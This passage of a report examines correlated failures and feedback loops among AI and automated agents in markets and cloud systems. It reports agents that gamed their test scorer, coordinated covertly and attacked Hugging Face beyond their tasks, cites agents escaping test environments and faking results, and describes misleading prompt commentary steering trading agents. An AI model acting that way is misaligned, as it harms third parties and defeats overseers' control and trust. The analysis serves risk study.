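Suppose that *N* agents each estimate the fair price of a share. Every agent's errors average zero over time and have variance *s*, the average squared error. The average correlation between two agents' errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of each agent with every other agent. Here there are *N* variances of *s*, and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances that average *rs*. The average error is the sum divided by *N*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *N*²:

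[*Ns* + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*] / *N*² = (1 − *r*)*s*/*N* + *rs*

The first term shrinks towards zero as more agents join, because their individual errors cancel out. The second term, *rs*, is the risk floor, the part of the agents' combined error that remains however many agents there are. The examples in the first section were the two extremes, with *r* at 0 for the hundred human operators and 1 for the hundred identical copies.

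In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated these quantities for language models making trading decisions. A single model's error had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so *r* was about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance of average error, *r* = 0.48 | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
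| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.00021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000021 |

A hundred such agents are equivalent to about two independent ones, because 0.021/0.0101 is about 2.1. Adding another 900 makes almost no difference. Ross and colleagues checked the formula by drawing groups of two to eight models. The results stayed close to the predicted curve, but the figures for larger groups are extrapolations.

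The formula also gives every agent the same weight. If one firm places half of all orders, its errors alone contribute *s*/4 to the variance, no matter how many small firms share the other half.

### Similar models and similar mistakes

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They fitted a straight line that predicted each model's trades from the price gap alone, and counted deviations from this line as error.

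This definition of error is broad. If two models buy the same share because analysts recommend it, their purchases count as correlated errors even if the analysts are right. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such trades can be well reasoned, and call them "non-corrective" instead of wrong.

Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ratings based on which chatbots' answers people voted for. Both measures predicted the correlation (p ≤ 0.001).

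Those p-values are too low because the 21 pairs aren't independent observations. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six points on the graph. There are only seven models, so adding a few more could easily change the pattern.

Ross and colleagues also found that sharing a provider made no significant difference, and concluded that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures. But this conclusion rests on very few cases, because only three of the 21 pairs of models can have shared a provider. They mention seven models in the text but list eight in the appendix, two from each of four companies. Leaving out any one of the eight leaves three pairs from the same provider.

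A higher correlation also doesn't have to mean a higher floor. Suppose a weak model's error has a part it shares with other models, with a variance of 0.010, and a part of its own, with a variance of 0.030. The correlation between two such models is 0.010/0.040 = 0.25. If stronger models cut their own part to 0.005, the correlation rises to 0.010/0.015 = 0.67, but the floor is still 0.010 because the shared part hasn't changed. Ross and colleagues accept that the floor rises only when the correlation increases by more than the variance falls. But they give one floor for the whole panel, so they don't show that it is higher for stronger models.

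Larger studies support the finding that models make similar errors. Ross and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found about 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Goel and colleagues found that such agreement increases with capability. However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people may well choose the same ones.

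### When every agent reads the same thing

Correlated behaviour can be useful when it is correct. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Language models traded alongside random traders, whose orders averaged zero, and the price rose whenever buy orders exceeded sell orders.

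The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders. With only language models trading, the gap between price and true value averaged about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that placed larger orders in response to a given gap closed more of it. Sonnet had the highest capability scores of the three but traded the most cautiously, so its market was the least accurate.

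This is weak evidence for replacing people with agents. The language models received an estimate of the true value in every round, while the random traders had no information. Human traders with the same estimate would also have beaten random orders, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse than the models.

Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the models still did better than random traders. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

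If a share worth $120 trades at $100, an agent that relies on the misleading comments values it at between $84 and $96, depending on how it reads the percentage, and sells when it should buy. With the generic comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading ones, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

Because the comments contained trading instructions, the experiment tests whether agents follow instructions as well as how they judge information. Ordinary news rarely includes such instructions, though an attacker could add them. The result still shows how a shared input can make agents fail together even when none of them is faulty on its own.

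Mixing different models can't remove errors that come from shared inputs. Ross and colleagues divide the shared error into a part that comes from a model's design and training, with variance *a*, and a part that comes from circumstances all agents face, with variance *p*. If a large market is split equally between *m* unrelated kinds of model, the variance of the agents' average error can't fall below *p* + *a*/*m*. Suppose *p* is 0.010 and *a* is 0.005. The minimum is then 0.015 with one kind of model and 0.011 with five, and adding more kinds can't bring it below 0.010.

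Some of the shared circumstances in the simulation were artificial. All the agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar times. Real firms hold different portfolios, which should make their agents' trades less alike.

### When each agent has its own information

People can turn independent errors into correlated ones by copying one another. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen and Lee (2025), tests whether language models do the same. It repeats an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders act one after another, each with a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

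Suppose the price stays at 50 and the first two traders buy. A third trader can infer that both had good signals. If his own signal is bad, it cancels one of theirs. The other good signal still makes the asset worth 70 on average, so he should buy too. The next trader faces the same calculation, and from then on everybody buys regardless of their own signals.

In a market where each trader's signal has a 70% chance of being right, traders might follow their own signals until buyers outnumber sellers by two, or the reverse, and then copy the majority. The herd would go the wrong way with a probability of 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or 15.5%. If 101 traders all followed their own signals instead, the chance that most would be wrong would be less than 1 in 50,000. Each trader who joins the herd acts sensibly, but the market loses the information in his signal.

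A price that adjusts can prevent this. After two purchases it would rise to about 84, and a third trader with a bad signal would sell, because he values the asset at only 70. In this version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee's four language models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, where the price adjusts so slowly that herding is sometimes profitable, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and never herded, while the professionals followed theirs in 51%.

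The models' explanations show that they mostly avoided herding by ignoring everyone else's trades, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the model valued the asset at either 70 or 30 from its own signal alone. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, although four of the six earlier traders had sold.

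Many agents can make the same error of ignoring other traders. In one round, every agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to trade at a price of 30 after a bad signal, because each had estimated the value at exactly 30. Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. A market full of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents would have moved the wrong way, although none of these errors counts as herding because the agents weren't copying one another.

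Hansen and Lee also induced herding by telling the models when theory favoured following the crowd. With this guidance, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version. The models' average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, so a trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar guidance. Just describing the model as a profit-maximising professional trader made little difference.

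Herding also became the best choice in 82% of decisions, up from just over a third, probably because each agent that followed the crowd made the run of one-sided trades longer for the next agent.

### When forecasts move the price

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* uses a sequence of eight trades, which leaves little time for a bubble to grow. It therefore provides less evidence about long booms than experiments in which agents trade or forecast over many periods. In one of these, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value (the value of its expected income) and showed only a slight tendency to form bubbles, while human traders consistently formed them.

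Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much more variety when they tested 15 models. Six agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so the price in each period is

(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so high forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, even if that price is far from the fundamental value.

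Saxena and colleagues first gave all six places to the same model. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, formed a bubble every time, with the price above 300 for at least three periods. A fifth did so in 40% of runs. Seven others formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. In the original experiment, five of six human groups formed bubbles.

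Saxena and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models are the most prone to bubbles, because weaker models can't extrapolate a trend well and stronger ones calculate the fundamental value. If so, risk doesn't simply rise with capability.

They then put six different models in one market, only two of which had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Mixing the models therefore prevented some bubbles but drew previously stable models into other bubbles.

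The researchers split the agents' squared errors into disagreement between agents and common error, which is the error of their average forecast. If the price is 100 and two agents forecast 90 and 110, all the error is disagreement. If both forecast 110, all of it is common. In the mixed market, 41% of the error was common. With six independent agents, about 17% would be. If the errors had equal variances and averaged zero, 41% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.29. That is lower than the 0.48 in the trading panel, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

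In a further test, one Gemini 3 Flash agent joined five Qwen3-14B agents. It first forecast 60, then began to predict what the others would do. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. An agent earns nothing when its forecast is off by more than 7, so sticking to 60 during a bubble would have been a losing strategy.

Bubbles took 6.6 periods to peak with six Qwen agents, 6.1 with Gemini in the market, and 9.2 when GPT-5 Mini replaced Gemini. Yet Gemini and GPT-5 Mini had behaved almost identically among their own copies, so a supervisor who tested each model only that way would have approved both.

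Gemini 3 Flash showed signs of having learned about the original experiment in training, and sometimes cited the price formula, which wasn't in the prompt. It might not anticipate other traders as well in an unfamiliar market.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the agents received the same information. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, so models that relied on their prompts acted independently. When Ross and colleagues put the same misleading comments in every prompt, that reliance led the models to act alike. A tendency to take the prompt at face value could explain both results.

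Suppose each agent's estimate is a weighted average of news that everyone reads and a signal that only that agent receives. The errors in the news and in each signal are independent, each with a variance of 1.

| Weight on shared news | Variance of one agent's error | Correlation between agents | Risk floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

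Agents that put 80% of the weight on the news are individually exactly as accurate as those that put 20% on it, but their risk floor is 16 times as high. The correlation between agents' errors depends on what their owners let them read, so the same model could be in either group.

How agents are rewarded also affects whether their errors coincide. Hansen and Lee paid agents according to what the asset turned out to be worth, so an agent that knew the fundamental value had reason to act on it. Saxena and colleagues paid them for predicting the market price, which gave even an informed agent reason to ignore the fundamental value during a bubble. Fund managers whose clients judge them every quarter may have incentives closer to those in the second study.

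The experiments also used different models. Even identical models can disagree, as the copies of DeepSeek's R1 did in the mutual-fund experiment. If agents reason differently from the same facts, some of their errors will cancel out.

Delegation raises the risk floor only if *rs* is higher for agents than for the people they replace. Suppose human traders' errors have a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.3, which gives a floor of 0.015. Agents with a floor of 0.010 would be an improvement, even though their errors are more correlated. Hansen and Lee compared how often people and models herd, but none of these studies measured the floor for people and agents who received the same misleading news, which is the most important comparison.

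### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors can do harm even without misleading news or a bubble. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for firms that each choose between their own judgement and a shared algorithm. Under some conditions, every firm gains by adopting the more accurate algorithm, yet firms do worse on average when all of them adopt it than when none do.

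In a simplified example of how this happens, two firms choose in random order and each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own reviewers rank her first half the time and last otherwise, independently of the other firm's. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and last otherwise.

| What the firms use | Chance that one of them hires her | Chance for each firm |
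|---|---|---|
| Both use reviewers | 75% | 37.5% |
| One uses the algorithm | 85% | 52.5% with the algorithm, 32.5% with reviewers |
| Both use the algorithm | 70% | 35% |

When both firms use reviewers, the second firm can still spot the candidate if the first misses her, so the chance that one of them hires her is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. When both use the algorithm, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, and the chance is only 70%. But switching from reviewers to the algorithm raises a firm's own chance of hiring her from 37.5% to 52.5% if the other firm uses reviewers, and from 32.5% to 35% if the other uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of 37.5%.

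Both firms would gain by sharing an algorithm if it ranked the best candidate first more than 75% of the time. The required accuracy rises with the number of firms. With five firms and a longer list of candidates, the independent reviewers would find her 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of the time.

Unlike a market crash, a missed candidate is a modest loss that recurs, and it may never appear in accident statistics. Banks that use the same model to assess borrowers could likewise all turn down a sound business, leaving it with nowhere else to borrow.

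### The CrowdStrike outage

The variance formula is much less useful for outages. An overpriced trade can offset an underpriced one, but an airport check-in desk that works unusually well can't make up for one that has stopped. The harm from an outage depends on how many parts fail at once, and a shared dependency can make that number very large.

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for attacks and can block them without human approval. The update relied on 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed.

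CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of them couldn't restart normally, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Falcon fits the definition of an autonomous agent, but the failure that day came from how CrowdStrike had tested and distributed the update, not from Falcon misjudging a threat. The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows computers, so market share can be a poor guide to how much damage a shared failure will do.

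Staggering updates is a fairly easy way to stop failures from coinciding. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited for reports, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company introduced staged releases afterwards. But computers still waiting for an update may be open to new attacks, and running different versions side by side can also cause problems, as it did at Knight Capital.

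Staggering updates could also help with AI agents. If a provider changes a model that hundreds of banks use, all their agents may start behaving differently on the same day. If the banks switched to the new version on different dates, the early ones would give the rest some warning of a fault.

### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank launched a project to study correlated decisions by AI agents. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the three institutions will build a simulated financial market in which language models manage portfolios, and compare these models with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the models interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

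BIS's project poster, *Project Logos*, also lists the effects of stress and possible ways to influence the agents' behaviour among the project's aims. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. BIS still described the project as ongoing in late August, and the partners don't appear to have published results by November 2026.

The comparison with rule-based managers should help show whether correlation rises when firms replace older trading software with language models. To learn whether the models are more alike than human managers, the partners would need to add people to the experiment. They would also need to know what real firms' agents read, because two funds that use different models may still subscribe to the same news service.

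## Whether interacting agents dampen or amplify disturbances

Agents that make unrelated errors can still amplify a disturbance if they react to one another. When a share price falls, one agent may sell to limit its losses, which lowers the price further and gives the next agent a reason to sell. Another agent may buy because the share now looks cheap, which slows the fall. Whether the agents steady the market depends on which reaction is stronger.

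### Loop gain

The loop gain, *g*, is the size of the further disturbance that agents cause for each unit of disturbance they react to. Suppose bad news lowers a share by £1, and for every £1 fall the agents sell enough to lower it by another 50p, so *g* is 0.5. The agents then react to the 50p fall and take off 25p, then 12.5p, and so on. The total fall, *T*, is the original £1 plus *g* times everything the agents react to, which is *T* itself:

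*T* = 1 + *gT*, so *T* = 1 / (1 − *g*)

The total fall is £2 when *g* is 0.5 and £10 when *g* is 0.9. When *g* is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the price keeps falling until the agents have nothing left to sell or the low price attracts other buyers.

The gain adds up across agents. Suppose each agent alone would lower the price by only 0.9p for every £1 fall:

| Agents reacting | Loop gain | Total fall after a £1 shock |
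|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | £1.10 |
| 50 | 0.45 | £1.82 |
| 100 | 0.90 | £10 |
| 110 | 0.99 | £100 |
| 112 | 1.008 | no limit |

The agents are the same in every row, and one tested alone would barely move the price. Yet adding the last ten agents, which brings the gain to 0.99, makes the fall ten times as large. This assumes that each new agent has its own shares to sell. Splitting one fund's shares among a hundred agents wouldn't raise the gain.

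Agents that buy when the price falls have a negative gain, which dampens the disturbance. If they offset 50p of every £1 fall, *g* is −0.5 and an initial fall of £1 ends at £1/1.5, or 67p. Adding 60 buying agents, each reacting as strongly as one of the 100 selling agents in the table, would lower the gain from 0.9 to 0.36 and the total fall from £10 to £1.56. If the buyers withdrew in a crisis, the gain would return to 0.9.

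Delay can make even a dampening reaction harmful. Suppose steady selling from outside would by itself hold a share's price £1 too low. Agents react to the price they saw a minute earlier, buying in proportion to how far it was too low or selling in proportion to how far it was too high.

| Loop gain | Gap in each of the first five minutes |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | £1.00, £0.50, £0.75, £0.63, £0.69 |
| −1 | £1.00, £0, £1.00, £0, £1.00 |
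| −1.5 | £1.00, −£0.50, £1.75, −£1.63, £3.44 |

The price settles with a gain of −0.5, but with a gain of −1.5 the agents keep overcorrecting and the swings grow. The same agents would have cut the gap to 40p if they had seen the effect of their purchases immediately. Fast agents therefore have an advantage, but they can't remove delays elsewhere, such as the minutes a new server takes to start. If the magnitude of the gain is above 1, faster reactions only make the disturbance grow sooner.

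### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1,000 points during the day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000. The staffs of the two US regulators responsible for futures and shares reconstructed the events in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010):

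1. At 2:32 pm in New York, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.
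3. By 2:45 pm the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' outstanding orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount that morning.
4. The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then stabilised and began to recover.
5. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
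6. By 3:08 pm the E-mini and most shares had largely recovered.

The rule of selling 9% of recent volume could create a feedback loop. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth like a "hot potato", which raised the volume and so made the algorithm sell faster. If each contract the algorithm sold led to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, the loop gain would be 0.09*k*. When buyers keep their contracts, *k* is 1 and the algorithm sells 10% faster than it would without the loop. If *k* is 10, the gain is 0.9 and the algorithm sells ten times as fast.

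Nobody has measured *k*, but the selling sped up greatly. Over the previous three days, trading had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, the algorithm would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it took no more than 20 minutes. The loop can't explain all of the increase in speed, because volume was already high that day.

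In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined what high-frequency traders did, using records of every E-mini trade over four days that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell considerably further.

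Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless found no significant overall change in how these traders' positions moved with prices. On ordinary days, the traders already tended to buy in the same second that the price rose and sell in the same second that it fell, though the relationship reversed after about ten seconds. This fits the idea that a feedback loop can become dangerous without any agent changing its behaviour. It doesn't prove that their trading moved the price, because prices and positions affect each other. The slower market makers did change their behaviour, and fewer of them traded.

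The arbitrageurs are the clearest example of relocated risk. While the price fell, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building positions bought. Kirilenko and colleagues show that traders who probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the difference. By buying futures, the arbitrageurs dampened the fall there, but they also sold shares, which spread it to the stock market. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) describes widespread disruption across trading venues within minutes and concludes that there was "no one culprit".

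The fund's algorithm had a design fault, since it ignored the price. But it sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts while the E-mini was recovering, so the crash must also have depended on the shortage of buyers and the other traders' reactions. The market data firm Nanex argues that the algorithm never sold to buyers already waiting in the market, but researchers cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half its orders were to sell at the best price available. The rules mattered too, because no E-mini trader had a duty to keep buying when others were selling.

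People would probably have avoided this crash. The same fund group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual orders alongside algorithms that took price and time into account. A trader watching the screen might well have stopped selling as the buyers disappeared. But frightened people have also caused crashes, as in 1929, when prices took much longer to recover than they did here, where they recovered within an hour.

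### Trading software on ordinary days

In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders and market makers took part in 45% of E-mini trading by volume. About half of the high-frequency traders' volume came from orders they had left in the market for others to accept. On the day of the crash, the high-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. Even so, they couldn't hold enough contracts to steady the market.

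The best evidence that algorithms help comes from comparing markets before and after automation. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) uses the New York Stock Exchange's automation of price quotes in 2003, which happened earlier for some shares than for others. Algorithmic trading increased as a result, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares. A smaller gap makes trading cheaper and suggests that more traders are competing to buy and sell. But the market was fairly calm at the time, and the paper leaves open whether algorithms would help as much in a turbulent one.

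Algorithms also help prices adjust to news. In *Do high frequency traders need to be regulated*, prices began to react to surprises in US economic announcements within a tenth of a second and had fully adjusted within five seconds. The traders who acted on a surprise together earned only about $19,000 per announcement in the main S&P 500 fund. A fast reaction to real news amplifies a disturbance only if traders push the price past the level that the news justifies.

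This is consistent with the evidence from the Flash Crash. If buying agents usually outweigh selling agents, the gain is low on most days and disturbances fade. But the gain can still rise when the buyers reach their limits, and no one could detect that risk from an average over a thousand calm days.

Research on newer AI trading agents provides little evidence on whether they dampen or amplify disturbances. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems whose developers had tested them in historical, simulated or live markets. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported including trading costs. Tests on historical prices can't measure the loop gain, because recorded prices don't react to the agent's orders.

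### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Software can amplify technical faults as well as price movements. On 19 and 20 October 2025, many websites and apps that depended on Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, stopped working properly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault began in the software that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia. Other computers look up these addresses to find the service.

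One program, the Planner, regularly produced plans listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carried out the plans. They ran independently in separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of one. None of these programs was an AI model, but they chose and made changes without human approval, so they count as simple agents.

That night one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then took unusually long to apply it. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest and began deleting old ones. At that moment the first Enactor replaced the latest plan with its own older plan, because it had checked the plan's age only at the start. The second Enactor then deleted that plan as too old, which removed every address for the service and left the system in a state that no Enactor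 could repair.

Each Enactor had followed its instructions, so the fault lay in how they interacted. The designers had added Enactors to make the service more reliable, but this failure could happen only because there was more than one. The delay also mattered, because the first Enactor's check would have been valid if that Enactor had acted promptly.

This first failure was a clash, but feedback loops followed. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 am, after about two and a half hours. By then the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them. A lease records which manager is responsible for a server, and AWS couldn't start new virtual machines on a server without one. So many servers needed new leases that the software's attempts to establish them timed out, and it had to try again.

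Suppose the software can process 100 leases a minute and each attempt to set up a lease expires after ten minutes. It can clear a queue of 900 in nine minutes. But if 3,000 servers are waiting, 2,000 attempts expire before it reaches them, and each has to rejoin the queue. The software might then spend all its time on attempts that are about to expire. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managers, and the leases were back by 5:28 am.

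Another loop began when AWS put new virtual machines into service before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks failed even where the equipment was healthy, so the software removed it, restored it after a successful check and then removed it again. This switching gave the checking system more work, which slowed it down and led it to remove whole locations. If a customer's application needed more capacity than the remaining locations had, its users got errors. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic removal, which solved that problem. The main disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

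Engineers managing the addresses by hand would have fallen behind, because DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of records, which need frequent changes as servers fail or fill up. They would also have made mistakes, including applying an out-of-date list. But they would probably not have deleted every address for a major service, and a colleague could have restored the list. People ended each of the main failures that night, but it took them hours.

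AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced two other changes. One limits how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. The other is a system that accepts less new work as the queue grows. Both lower the loop gain without making any single program more intelligent.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

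The agents in the first two cases followed fairly simple rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack it or to work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found during a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices.

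There had been warnings since late June, when agents in earlier tests were already leaving one another messages on a shared internal system. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, investigated and replaced the system, which erased the messages. On 7 July it approved a restart and began launching tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Within a day some had found a new way to exchange messages.

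About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR found that the attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to trick the software that scored their tests. Some agents assigned tasks to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

These totals alone don't prove that the agents amplified one another's activity. In the three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. The next three hours added 765, about a third fewer. Much of the later growth came after OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

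The events of 11 July are stronger evidence. Early that morning one agent made a breakthrough against Hugging Face, and another repeated it and shared the result. Participation then rose from about 20% to over 90% among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours. One agent's success had changed what hundreds of others were doing. Some agents may have taken part only briefly, and METR notes that the agents' attempts to coordinate sometimes broke down into conflict.

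Unlike the Enactors, these agents were clearly at fault individually. METR reports that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, so they were likely to make the same errors of judgement. But the interaction also mattered. METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results alone.

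OpenAI's arrangements also contributed to the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards. The shared system didn't keep its users' activity separate. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The restart on 7 July suggests that repairing only one of these weaknesses might not have prevented the incident.

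Some human testers might also have cheated on an impossible task, but it is hard to imagine 700 of them secretly attacking another company for days. If each had an independent 1% chance of telling a manager, the chance that none did would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000. Agents copied from one model don't provide this protection if they all make the same judgement.

The people supervising the agents did less well. OpenAI accepts that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel its access credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment on 12 July,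 for reasons METR doesn't know, so the attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What case reports can't show

These cases show that agents can amplify a disturbance, but not how often they do. Companies and regulators investigate when something has gone badly wrong. If they publish reports only on disturbances that grew, every report will describe amplification, whether agents amplify 1% of disturbances or 90%.

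The missing cases could easily change the conclusion. Suppose a cloud company's software makes a million corrections a year and one of them causes a major outage, while engineers making the same corrections by hand would have caused three. The software has prevented two outages on balance, but the public record contains only the one it caused. AWS lists seven public summaries of major failures between August 2019 and October 2025, but not the occasions when an Enactor replaced a failing server's address before customers noticed.

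Incident counts have the same weakness. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These cases show that the July incident wasn't unique, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times the agents ran and how many incidents nobody noticed.

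Reports also depend on what the organisation involved reveals. AWS wrote its own account. OpenAI let METR's team see over a thousand transcripts but set the dates it could investigate. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what is noted in the report. METR also admits that it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators when deciding how to draft the report.

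The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had partly falsified. The broad counts are probably more reliable than the explanations of individual agents' aims.

Operators can learn more by measuring the loop gain before anything fails. For example, they could slow a few servers and record how much extra load the other agents' reactions create. If the gain is 0.5, the total disturbance will be twice the one they introduced. They would have to repeat the test with less spare capacity and more agents, because the gain measured on a quiet night may be much lower than during an emergency.

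## Whether people or automatic limits can stop a failure in time

An operator who has measured the loop gain still needs a way to reduce it once a disturbance starts to grow. Either a person notices and takes over, or a mechanism stops the agents automatically. Engineers took hours to end the Amazon outage, and Knight Capital's router kept trading for 45 minutes while staff searched for the fault. Bainbridge gave reasons to expect such delays, and researchers have since run many experiments on how well people take over.

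### People taking over from automation

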